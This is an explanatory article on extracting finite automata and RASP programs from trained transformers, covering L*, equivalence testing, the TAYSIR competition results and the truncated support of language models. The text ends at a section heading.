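# Extracting automata and symbolic programs from trained transformers and language models

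## Finite automata, RASP programs and what it means to extract one

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Training sets a transformer's numerical weights, often billions of them, and nobody can predict what the network will do by reading them. Automata extraction and program extraction are attempts to replace a trained transformer, or part of what it does, with a *surrogate*, a simpler object that a person can read and a computer can check. The surrogate is usually a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states, or a short program in a language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. Some questions that are hard to answer about a network are routine to answer about a surrogate. For example, a standard algorithm lists the strings on which two automata differ, shortest first, but no comparable procedure exists for two large networks.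 Most of the research uses small transformers trained on artificial languages, because the experimenter then knows the right answer in advance.

### Languages and the machines that recognise them

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A *string* is any finite sequence of those symbols, including the empty string, and a *language* in the technical sense is a set of strings. The *regular languages* are those that can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set by union, concatenation and the star, which repeats a pattern zero or more times. For example, (01)* is the regular language that contains the empty string, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on.

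A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. A transition table gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. The machine reads a string from left to right and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. A DFA for (01)* needs three states, A, B and C, where A is the start state and the only accepting one. From A, a 0 leads to B and a 1 leads to C. From B, a 1 leads back to A and a 0 leads to C. From C, both symbols lead back to C, so C is a *dead state*, and no string that reaches it can be accepted. On 0101 the machine goes through B, A, B and A, and accepts. On 011 it goes through B, A and C, and rejects.

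DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages. A *Moore machine* is a DFA whose states carry arbitrary labels instead of accept or reject. In the example, A could carry the label "a 0 may follow, or the string may end" and B the label "only a 1 may follow". Researchers often train transformers to predict labels like these, and Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that several such training tasks amount to imitating a Moore machine.

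### Why the language alone fixes the smallest DFA

In the language (01)*, adding the same continuation to the prefixes 01 and 0101 gives two strings that are either both in the language or both outside it, so a DFA can use one state for both prefixes. Any correct DFA must put 0 and 01 in different states, because adding a 1 turns 0 into 01, which is in the language, and 01 into 011, which is not. Sorting every possible prefix by this test gives three groups: strings already in the language (state A), strings that need one more 1 (state B), and strings such as 1 or 00 that no continuation can bring into the language (state C).

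John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a language is regular exactly when the test produces finitely many groups. The smallest DFA for the language then has one state per group, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. The theorem also shows that no DFA can recognize correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth, because the prefixes "(", "((", "(((" and so on all need different numbers of closing brackets and therefore fall into infinitely many groups.

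The grouping depends only on which strings belong to the language, so someone who can only run a network on chosen strings has, in principle, the information needed to build its minimal DFA. But two networks that compute the same language in quite different ways have the same minimal DFA, so the DFA alone cannot show how a given network computes the language.

### The test languages

The same few languages come up in experiment after experiment. Several are from a set of seven that Masaru Tomita published in 1982.

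| Language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Binary strings with an odd number of 1s | 2 |
| Tomita 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | An even block of 0s follows every odd block of 1s | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
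| Tomita 7 | A block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 |
| Bounded Dyck, 2 bracket types, depth 2 | Well-nested brackets, at most 2 open at once | 8 |
| Bounded Dyck, 4 bracket types, depth 3 | Well-nested brackets, at most 3 open at once | 86 |

The *bounded Dyck languages* are the larger test cases. A DFA for one of them must track which brackets are open and in what order. With n types of bracket, there are nⁱ ways to have i brackets open, so a depth limit of k gives 1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ states, plus one dead state. The smallest bounded Dyck language is (01)*, with 0 as the opening bracket, 1 as the closing bracket and a depth limit of one.

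The number of states in an automaton is a poor predictor of how hard it is for transformers to learn. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, recovered the exact DFA for the 86-state Dyck language from trained transformers, but their transformer for two-state Parity remained imperfect. When Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers on Parity strings of length 32 and tested them at length 100, the models made their first mistake after only about 17 symbols on average. Chiang and Cholak proved in 2022 that there are transformer weights that compute Parity, but training tends not to produce them. Part of the reason is that changing any single input symbol changes the answer, and transformers tend to learn functions that are less sensitive to individual symbols. Lin (2026), in *Understanding Transformers through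 the Lens of Logic and Automata*, credits tools from logic with much of what is now understood about this weakness, which extends to other tasks that require tracking a changing state.

### A transformer in outline

The input to a transformer is a sequence of *tokens*, which in these experiments are usually single symbols. The network turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*, and models of the GPT-2 type add a second vector for the token's position. The sum starts that position's *residual stream*, a running total that every layer adds to. Each layer has two parts. In the first, *attention heads* move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position it can access, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average another set of vectors computed from the same positions,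 and adds the result to the stream. The second part is a small *feed-forward* network, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. A language model generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating until it draws an end symbol. In these language models, a head can access only the current position and earlier ones. A transformer can also be a classifier whose final output means accept or reject.

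None of this involves a state passed from one step to the next. A *recurrent* neural network, the older design for sequences, keeps a single vector and computes a new one from the old vector and the next symbol. That is already a transition function, with vectors in place of a DFA's states. A researcher can put the network into a chosen state, feed it one symbol and see which state follows. A transformer has no place to insert a state. It processes all positions in parallel, and its successive steps run through the layers, whose number does not grow with the string, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) stress in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Adriaensen and Maene therefore compare it to the *generalised* transition function of a DFA, which maps a whole prefix to the state it leads to. On that view, a transformer can represent the right state at every position without stepping from one state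 to another.

### RASP

Weiss and colleagues designed a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), as a model of computation for transformers, to play the role that finite automata play for recurrent networks. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (`indices`, counted from 0), and every sequence it computes has the same length as the input. Ordinary operations such as addition or comparison apply to each position separately. Only `select` and `aggregate`, used together, bring in information from other positions. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a square table of true/false entries with a row for each query and a column for each key. `aggregate` takes this table and a sequence of values, and returns for each row the average of the values in the columns marked true.

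This program computes the share of each letter in a string of a's and b's:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share_a = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
share_b = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
```

On the input "abaa", the program's first line compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so all sixteen entries of the table are true. The second line forms the sequence [1, 0, 1, 1], with a 1 wherever the letter is a. It then averages the whole sequence for every row, which gives [3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4]. For b, the sequence is [0, 1, 0, 0] and the result is 1/4 at each position.

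Now change the first line to `select(indices, indices, <=)`. The table becomes a triangle, in which each position selects only itself and what came before, as in a language model:

```
T F F F
T T F F
T T T F
T T T T
```

The result is now the running share of a, [1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4]. With `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` instead, each position selects all positions that hold the same letter. Counting the true entries in each row gives [3, 1, 3, 3], the number of times each position's letter occurs.

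A RASP program can check whether a string with one type of bracket is balanced by subtracting the running share of closing brackets from that of opening brackets. The string is balanced if the difference never falls below zero and ends at zero. Weiss and colleagues extend this to two types of bracket that need not nest properly with each other, and their program compiles to a transformer with two layers and three heads in all. The program has no depth limit, whereas a DFA needs extra states for every additional level. A program and an automaton can therefore describe the same behaviour on short strings but differ considerably in how they extend it to longer ones.

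*Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. RASP's sequences correspond to the contents of the residual stream, its position-by-position operations to the feed-forward layers, and a `select` with its `aggregate` to an attention head. The correspondence with attention is only approximate, because the entries in RASP's selection tables are either true or false, while a real head's attention weights are graded. The later dialect D-RASP removes this difference by using softmax weights. RASP also forbids loops whose length depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

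A RASP program for a task shows that some transformer could solve the task that way, but not that a transformer trained on the task does so. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by recovering programs from trained models.

### What the extractor can see

*Black-box* extraction requires only running the network on chosen strings and recording its output, which may be an accept-or-reject decision or a set of next-token probabilities. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this approach. It does not depend on the network's architecture. In the winning entry to TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in extracting surrogate models, Aichernig and co-authors applied the same black-box method to recurrent networks and transformers.

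Other methods also record *activations*, the vectors inside the network as it processes a string. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, a baseline supplied by the organisers. It runs a dataset through a recurrent network, clusters the hidden vectors, makes each cluster a state, and finds the transitions by starting the network at the centre of each cluster and feeding it every symbol in turn. That last step is impossible with a transformer because a transformer has no such state to start from. Adriaensen and Maene instead record the vectors just before the unembedding and use them to search for strings on which a proposed automaton gives the wrong output.

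Extraction from *weights* starts with the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues rewrite a transformer's matrices as lines of a program, then run the model on many inputs to find which lines they can delete without changing its predictions. The remaining lines still correspond to particular parts of the network, which black-box methods cannot show. This approach requires full access to the model and has so far been restricted to small models.

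### Fidelity and correctness

*Fidelity* is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the network. *Correctness* is agreement with the *target language*, the one the trainers had in mind. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a network that has learned the wrong language. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on the language of strings made only of 1s (Tomita 1 in the table), and in one experiment the training data contained only strings from the language. With no 0s in the data, the networks had no examples from which to learn the dead state that a 0 leads to. On test strings of length 100, scored over the last ten positions, their accuracy was 0.000. The extracted machines agreed with the networks on those same positions with a score of 1.000. Each machine had a single state and accepted every string, which accurately described what the networks had learned. If the method had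 been judged by whether it returned the textbook DFA, all three training runs would have counted as failures of extraction.

Fidelity figures also depend on what counts as agreement. Huang and colleagues use *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program's top prediction equals the transformer's at every position scored in training, and they call an extraction faithful if this share is at least 90 percent. This is much stricter than scoring each position separately. If disagreements occurred independently at each position, a surrogate that agreed with the network at 99 percent of positions would match it throughout only about 37 percent of strings with 100 scored positions. Every such figure is also measured on a sample of inputs, so high fidelity on short strings may not hold on long ones.

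### From recurrent networks to transformers

Cleeremans and colleagues observed in 1989 that a simple recurrent network trained on a regular language sorts its hidden vectors into clusters that resemble the states of a DFA, and during the 1990s several groups developed this into methods for extracting rules. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each dimension of the hidden space into equal intervals and treated each resulting cell as a possible state. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and their networks had eight hidden values, while later ones have hundreds or thousands. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoided the fixed grid by using the network as the teacher for L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from questions about chosen strings. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*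 (2022), by the same three researchers, describes networks that had perfect accuracy on training and test data but had learned a different language from the intended one. The extracted automata revealed strings that these networks misclassified. Transformers first appeared in this work in 2023, when they made up two of the 21 networks in the TAYSIR competition proper, and one of those had a single layer with vectors of length 12. Adriaensen and Maene applied L* to transformer classifiers in 2024, and by 2026 Bhattamishra and colleagues were extracting DFAs from language models with up to seven billion parameters.

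## Learning an automaton by querying a transformer classifier

L* builds a DFA for an unknown language using two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether a given string is in the language. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed DFA recognizes exactly that language. If it does not, the answer must include a *counterexample*, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly. The source of the answers is called the *teacher*. In extraction, the teacher is the trained network, so a DFA counts as wrong if it disagrees with the network, even if it matches the language the network was trained to recognize.

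### L* by hand on (01)*

Suppose a transformer has learned (01)* perfectly. L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an *observation table*, with rows labeled by prefixes and columns labeled by suffixes. An entry is "yes" if the transformer accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Some prefixes are *candidates* for states. The rest are *extensions*, which are candidates with one more symbol appended, and they show where the transitions lead.

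At the start, the empty string is the only candidate and the only suffix. Its entry is "yes", and its extensions 0 and 1 both have the entry "no". No candidate has a "no" row, so a machine built from this table would have no state to move to after reading 0 or 1. A table is *closed* when every extension has the same row as some candidate. To close this one, L* makes 0 a candidate and adds the extensions 00 and 01.

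| | Prefix | Suffix: (empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | (empty) | yes |
| Candidate | 0 | no |
| Extension | 1 | no |
| Extension | 00 | no |
| Extension | 01 | yes |

L* can now form a hypothesis with one state for each distinct candidate row. The "yes" state is the start state and the only accepting state. From the start state, both symbols lead to the "no" state, because the prefixes 0 and 1 both have "no" rows. From the "no" state, a 0 leads back to the same state and a 1 leads to the start state, because 00 has a "no" row and 01 has a "yes" row. This two-state machine classifies every string of length 0 or 1 correctly, but it wrongly accepts 11, so the first equivalence query returns 11 as a counterexample.

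L* adds 11 and its prefix 1 to the candidates. The candidates 0 and 1 now have the same row, but appending 1 to each gives 01, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. A table is *consistent* when candidates with equal rows still have equal rows after any one symbol is appended to both. This table is inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the suffix 1, which distinguishes the two candidates.

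| | Prefix | Suffix: (empty) | Suffix: 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | (empty) | yes | no | A |
| Candidate | 0 | no | yes | B |
| Candidate | 1 | no | no | C |
| Candidate | 11 | no | no | C |
| Extension | 00 | no | no | C |
| Extension | 01 | yes | no | A |
| Extension | 10 | no | no | C |
| Extension | 110 | no | no | C |
| Extension | 111 | no | no | C |

The table is closed and consistent, and its three distinct rows are the states A, B and C of the smallest DFA for (01)*. The second equivalence query succeeds. The run uses 14 different membership queries.

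Each row is a finite part of the Myhill–Nerode test. Prefixes with different rows must belong to different groups, so the table never shows more states than the smallest DFA has. Every counterexample adds at least one state, so L* finishes if the network's language is regular. If it is not regular, L* keeps adding states forever. For a close variant of the algorithm, the University of Oxford's lecture notes *DFA learning* give an upper limit of m²(1 + k) membership queries for filling the table, where m is the number of states and k the number of symbols. For (01)*, with m = 3 and k = 2, the limit is 27. Being able to choose the strings matters a great deal, because finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard.

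### Testing a hypothesis with random strings

A program can answer a membership query by running the network on the string. An equivalence query is harder. A program can compare two DFAs by checking every reachable pair of states, of which there are finitely many, but a network provides no such finite list to check. Testing all short strings is not enough either, because there are more than two million binary strings of length 20 or less, and the network and the proposed automaton may first disagree on a longer one. Every practical version of L* for networks replaces the equivalence query with an approximate test.

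Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proposed drawing random strings from some fixed distribution and comparing the hypothesis with the teacher on each. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the hypothesis passes. Suppose a hypothesis is bad, in the sense that it disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of the strings in the distribution. The chance that q independent draws all miss the disagreement is then at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). L* may submit many hypotheses, and each is another chance for a bad one to slip through, so the number of draws has to rise from one test to the next. For the i-th equivalence query it is

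q = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2), rounded up.

This keeps the chance of passing a bad hypothesis below δ/2ⁱ at the i-th test, and therefore at most δ over the entire run. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the first test needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the alphabet.

The guarantee's weak point is that it covers only the distribution from which the test strings are drawn. If these are uniformly random binary strings of length 20, only about one in a million is in (01)*, so an automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly pass the test against a network that recognizes the language perfectly. The guarantee would still hold, because the automaton and the network agree on nearly all such strings.

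*Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (Zuurmond, 2024) reports a less artificial case from experiments on recurrent networks. The language consisted of the digits 1 to 5 in order, with any letters scattered among them. One extracted DFA returned to its start state after a digit out of sequence instead of permanently rejecting the string. The random test did not find this flaw, which affected only 24 of 8,928 test strings, well within the permitted error of 1 percent. Of 200 runs with the same settings, 119 returned the exact target.

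### Testing a hypothesis against a partition of the activations

Weiss and colleagues use a recurrent network's hidden vectors to look for counterexamples. They divide the space of these vectors into cells and treat each cell as a state of a second automaton. To find a cell's transitions, they start from the first vector that reached it, feed the network each symbol separately, and note which cells the new vectors fall in. Because the second automaton is finite, a program can traverse it in parallel with the hypothesis and stop at any conflict between them.

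The simplest conflict is a string that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse, which gives L* a counterexample. Another conflict occurs when two strings u and v reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix s leads to acceptance from one of those states and to rejection from the other. The program runs the network on us and on vs. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample for L*. If they agree on both, the cell contains vectors that the network treats differently. A support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a boundary between two groups of points, then splits the cell in two, and the walk resumes. The partition grows one cell at a time, and only in response to a conflict.

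A walk that ends without conflict does not prove that the hypothesis matches the network, because the partition may be too coarse. Suppose the walk checks the two-state hypothesis for (01)* using two cells, one for vectors on which the network accepts and one for vectors on which it rejects. From the start, 0 and 1 both lead to the rejecting cell, as the hypothesis predicts. The walk then explores that cell from the first vector that arrived there, which belongs to the string 0, and finds that the network rejects 00 and accepts 01, also as predicted. No unexplored cell remains, so the walk ends without testing the counterexample 11. If 0 and 1 had been in separate cells, the walk would have continued from 1 and found the counterexample at its next step.

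Weiss and colleagues guard against this by making the first split aggressive, typically along the ten dimensions that differ most, which can create up to 1,024 cells. They also check a few extra strings before accepting a hypothesis. Without these precautions, most first hypotheses passed immediately, and on random five-state languages over three symbols, the DFAs' agreement with the networks fell from 1.00 to roughly 0.65.

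The partition brings little benefit on easy languages. Random tests of up to 1,000 strings recovered all seven Tomita languages from recurrent networks in about ten seconds each, versus less than one second with the partition. Balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z were harder, because a random string over those 28 symbols hardly ever contains deep, correct nesting. In 400 seconds, random testing of one network produced two counterexamples and a DFA that handled nesting to depth 2. The partition test found a new counterexample every few seconds, most nested one level deeper than the last, and reached depth 8. It also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

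### Two adaptations to transformers

Random testing works on a transformer without changes, but the partition method does not, because it needs to start from a vector and feed in one more symbol.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, get around this by making a recurrent copy of the transformer. They call the copy a *deterministic continuous state automaton*, which is a DFA with vectors in place of its finite set of states. It is an ordinary recurrent network, either a simple RNN, an LSTM or a GRU. The transformer is usually BERT, which reads a whole string at once and classifies it from the vector at a special marker in front. Zhang and colleagues train the copy to accept and reject the same strings as BERT and to end each string with a hidden vector close to BERT's vector at the marker. The copy uses BERT's final classification layer unchanged. L* with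 the partition test then extracts a DFA from the copy.

They tested this on 16 regular languages and measured how often the DFA agreed with the transformer. For eight languages, all of which the transformer had learned perfectly, agreement was 1.000. For five that it had failed to learn, agreement ranged from 0.691 to 0.996. Matching the vectors as well as the answers helped. When they matched only the answers, agreement on Tomita 6 dropped from 0.760 to 0.510, about what guessing would give.

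Adriaensen and Maene run the transformer on a string and place the last vector before the unembedding in a cell. To follow a transition, they run the transformer on the whole of the longer string to get its vector. This full pass replaces the recurrent step.

Adriaensen and Maene object that Zhang and colleagues' copy is redundant. They argue that a transformer that recognises a regular language must, in effect, compute the state each prefix leads to, so its own vectors can be used instead of the copy's. They add that the states of an automaton extracted from the copy correspond to the copy's vectors, not the transformer's.

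The objection is sound as far as behaviour goes. Zhang and colleagues justify the copy partly by arguing that transformers are non-deterministic, since a symbol's embedding depends on its position. But a trained classifier gives the same answer every time it runs on the same string, which is all L* needs. With the copy as teacher, L* searches for strings on which the DFA differs from the copy, so any errors in the copy carry over to the DFA. Zhang and colleagues found DFAs of around 30 states for some languages that the transformer had not mastered and read this as a sign that transformers memorise strings, but some of those states may come from errors in the copy.

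The Parity result also needs caution. The copy agreed with the transformer on 49.94 percent of strings, while the DFA that L* extracted from the copy agreed with the transformer on 99.63 percent. If both figures are right, the DFA and the copy disagree on at least 49 percent of strings. The DFA is then a very poor description of the copy, and its closeness to the transformer has some other cause, which the paper does not explain. In four other rows, including those for Tomita 3 and Tomita 6, the DFA is also closer to the transformer than the copy is, though by less.

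However, the copy has an advantage. In a recurrent network, the current vector and the next symbol determine the next vector, so two strings with the same vector have the same future. When a transformer's string grows by one symbol, the transformer computes the new final vector from that symbol and the vectors that earlier layers computed at previous positions, without using the old final vector. A classifier for (01)* could therefore give 0 and 1 nearly the same final vector, because it rejects both, and still accept 01 and reject 11. Cells in the space of final vectors would then merge strings that belong in different states, and a wrong hypothesis could pass more easily. Adriaensen and Maene reduce this danger in their main experiments by training the transformer to output the state itself, which pushes the vectors for different states apart.

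### Learning Moore machines

Some transformers are trained to output states, or the set of symbols that may come next, rather than yes or no. For these, Adriaensen and Maene use a version of L* that learns Moore machines. Each entry in the observation table is a label instead of "yes" or "no", and each state takes the label in its row's empty-suffix column. The definitions of "closed" and "consistent" stay the same.

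More informative labels make learning easier. For (01)*, if each prefix is labelled with what may follow it, the empty string, 0 and 1 have three different labels in the first column. L* then finds all three states from seven strings, and its first hypothesis is correct. With yes-or-no labels, L* needed the counterexample 11 to separate 0 from 1.

### Which machines came out

Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers with one layer, four attention heads and vectors of length 16. Each training set had 10,000 strings of length 32, and each test set had 1,000 strings of length 100. They trained three networks per language from different random starting points. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds and used the latest hypothesis at that point. Following Weiss and colleagues, they used an aggressive first split along ten dimensions, and they supplied all eight strings of length three as starting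 examples.

Among their languages, *First* contains all strings that begin with 1. The *Grid* languages track a walker on a row of two or three squares. One symbol means a step left and the other a step right, and a step past the edge leaves the walker in place. The Dyck languages have one type of bracket, written 0 and 1, so the depth-1 language is (01)* again. The accuracies below are for the last ten positions of the test strings, averaged over three networks. The first-mistake column gives the average length up to which the network makes no error, with a maximum of 101.

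| Language | Network correct | First mistake | Surrogate matches network | Runs returning the target | Accepted strings only: network correct | Accepted strings only: surrogate matches network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones (Tomita 1) | 1.000 | 101.0 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| First | 0.650 | 59.3 | 0.650 | 2 of 3 | 0.417 | 1.000 |
| Grid, 2 squares | 1.000 | 101.0 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
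| Grid, 3 squares | 0.950 | 77.1 | 0.950 | 3 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Dyck, depth 1 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 0.996 | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck, depth 2 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 0.621 |
| Parity | 0.458 | 17.1 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 | 0.471 | 0.517 |

In the main experiment, 19 of the 21 extractions returned exactly the target machine, most in about a quarter of a second or less. One of the three networks for First had not learned the language well, and its extraction timed out. The table also shows that scoring only the final positions can miss mistakes. The networks for Dyck depth 2 were right at all of the last ten positions, yet they made their first mistake after 45 symbols on average. The machines extracted from them match the target, so they do not reproduce those mistakes.

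The last two columns show what happened when the training set contained only strings in the language. The networks for Ones accepted everything, and correctness also collapsed for the other three languages whose smallest DFA has a dead state. It stayed about the same for the three languages without one. Dead states matter because the network receives a score at every position and so trains on every prefix of every string. In the Grid languages and Parity, any short string can begin a longer accepted string, so the network trains on all of them. A string that has entered a dead state cannot begin an accepted string, so the network never trains on one.

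For Ones, First and Dyck depth 1, L* extracted small machines that were the targets without their dead states, and these matched the networks almost everywhere. Adriaensen and Maene report that L* recovered the target in two of the three runs for Dyck depth 1. They must mean the target without its dead state, because the complete machine would have agreed with those networks at none of the scored positions. For Dyck depth 2, all three extractions timed out, and the large machines that L* had reached by then agreed with the networks on 62 percent of the scored positions. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that the transformers' bias towards less sensitive functions led the networks to learn simpler languages, but they did not test this.

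### A perfect score for the wrong machine

A common metric for such networks is *sequence accuracy*. The network predicts at every position which symbols may come next and whether the string may end. A string counts as accepted if the network allows each of its symbols in turn and then allows it to end. Adriaensen and Maene show by construction that a network can have perfect sequence accuracy without representing the dead state.

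The two-square Grid machine steps right on 0 and left on 1. Its left square can be labelled "a 0 may follow, or the string may end" and its right square "only a 1 may follow". With these labels, when the machine reads 011, which is not in (01)*, it permits the 0 and moves right, then permits the 1 and moves left. It does not permit the final 1, so the evaluator correctly counts the string as rejected. The evaluator also counts every other string outside the language as rejected, and the machine gets a perfect score. But after 011 the machine is still on the left square, where the string may end, while the true machine for (01)* is in its dead state and permits nothing. Sequence accuracy cannot detect this difference because it ignores everything after the first forbidden symbol.

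How serious this is depends on how one reads the network's output. The Grid machine recognises (01)* if a single forbidden symbol is enough to reject the string. Weiss and colleagues use a rule of this kind to turn recurrent language models into teachers for L*. If acceptance depends only on the output at the last position, the machine recognises a different language. The difference is visible in an extracted Moore machine, which has two states where the target has three.

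### Parity and the limits of the test

The transformers learned every language in the main experiment except Parity. Two of the three extractions for Parity still returned the two-state target machine, in 0.24 and 0.12 seconds. Anyone who saw only those machines would conclude that the transformers had learned it.

L* produces the two-state machine as its first hypothesis if the network correctly classifies the five strings in the first table (the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11). The equivalence test then determines whether L* keeps this hypothesis or refines it. The test explores short strings before long ones and stops when it has no new cells to explore. In two runs, it stopped before reaching any string that the transformer misclassifies. In the third, it found a disagreement, and L* then kept adding states until the time limit.

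Over the last ten positions of the test strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers 49.6 percent of the time on average across the three runs, which is no better than chance for a language with two labels. In the two runs that returned the target, the extracted machine's agreement with the network must equal the network's own accuracy. The gap between average accuracy (0.458) and average agreement (0.496) therefore comes entirely from the third run, in which the large machine from the unfinished extraction matched the transformer only about 11 percentage points more often than the target machine would have.

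Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method extracted the correct automaton wherever the transformer had learned the language. Their table supports that, but it also shows that the method can return the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language. Extracting the correct automaton is therefore weak evidence that the transformer has learned the language. Checking a few long random strings would have exposed the problem, because about half of those of length 100 are counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues recommend such a check when no labelled examples are available, using, for example, 100 random strings of up to 100 symbols. The check would not have produced a small and faithful automaton, however. L* would probably have run to the time limit in all three cases, since an automaton that matches an imperfect network can need a great many states.

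### Transformers in the TAYSIR competition

In the TAYSIR competition, teams ran their extraction methods on the same trained networks. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted surrogates. Half of a surrogate's score depended on its error, and the other half on its memory use and running time. Eyraud and colleagues explain that the organisers measured error against the network's output even where they knew the true labels, so the score reflected fidelity to the network rather than correctness.

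One of the two competition transformers was a single-layer classifier for a regular language over 64 symbols, with perfect accuracy on its test data. The three best surrogates for it all had zero error, and their ranking depended largely on memory use. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won overall with *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They ran L* and a related algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani, and answered equivalence queries with large numbers of test strings, including the validation strings the organisers supplied. They extracted a two-state DFA from the transformer.

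The runners-up also found two states. In *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) used random testing with ε and δ both set to 0.01 and test strings of length 22. Their extraction took 16 seconds, 129 membership queries and one equivalence query. The alphabet has 64 symbols, so the first closed table of a two-state machine contains exactly 129 strings: the empty string, 64 strings of one symbol and 64 of two. L* therefore produced only one hypothesis.

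Results for a recurrent network in the same track, also with 64 symbols, are a reason for caution about that agreement. Mayr and colleagues again got two states, after 129 membership queries and one equivalence query, while Muškardin and colleagues got 18 states from the same network. In the official evaluation the two-state machine had an error of 1 in 100,000 and the 18-state machine an error of 2 in 100,000, so the test data barely distinguished them. When Muškardin and colleagues applied stronger tests, they found many counterexamples to their 18-state machine, and the hypothesis grew substantially. For another recurrent network, a surrogate with eight states had no errors in the evaluation, but a stronger test led to one with ten. Zero error on the competition's test strings is therefore not enough to establish that the two-state DFA for the transformer is exact. It may well be, since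 two teams with different tests arrived at the same size and Muškardin and colleagues reported no counterexamples to it.

The other transformer was a language model with eight layers and vectors of length 256, trained on natural-language data with an alphabet of 33 symbols. Its output for a string was a number between 0 and 1. Muškardin and colleagues divided the observed numbers into 20 intervals, used the intervals as labels and learned a Moore machine, stopping after 200 rounds. The machine had 1,412 states and won the task with a squared error 28 percent below that of the organisers' baseline. The automaton from Mayr and colleagues had 218 states and an error 8 percent below the baseline. The winning machine runs quickly and uses little memory, but it is far too large for a person to read.

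## Recovering the set of strings a language model can generate

A classifier answers membership queries directly, because its output is yes or no. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the softmax function never makes any of them exactly zero, so in principle the model can generate every string over its alphabet. The DFA for that language has one state and is uninformative. Bhattamishra and colleagues obtain a more useful language by taking into account that generation software usually discards unlikely tokens at each step, which makes many strings impossible.

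### From probabilities to a set of strings

A *truncation rule* turns the probabilities after a prefix into a set of allowed tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows stops before the word "light", and the model gives "light" 98.3 percent and "sunlight" 1.3 percent. With the fraction set to 0.05, the threshold is 4.9 percent and only "light" passes. In a fantasy story that stops after "The battle that ensued", the top token is "was" with 70.3 percent. The threshold drops to 3.5 percent, so "lasted", "between" and "left" also pass, but "would", at 3.2 percent, does not.

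The *truncated support* of a language model is the set of strings it can generate under a rule that limits which symbols can come next. A string belongs to this set if the rule allows each symbol given the ones before it, and allows the end symbol after the last one. A program can therefore answer a membership query by running the model on the string and checking that the rule allows every step.

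Once a token passes the truncation rule, its exact probability doesn't affect whether a string is in the support. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a string's next symbol has probability 0.1 and another symbol has probability 0.9. Under min-p with a fraction of 0.05, the string is in the support if it is allowed to end there, even though the model would generate it less than once in ten billion attempts.

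### Why the examples need labels

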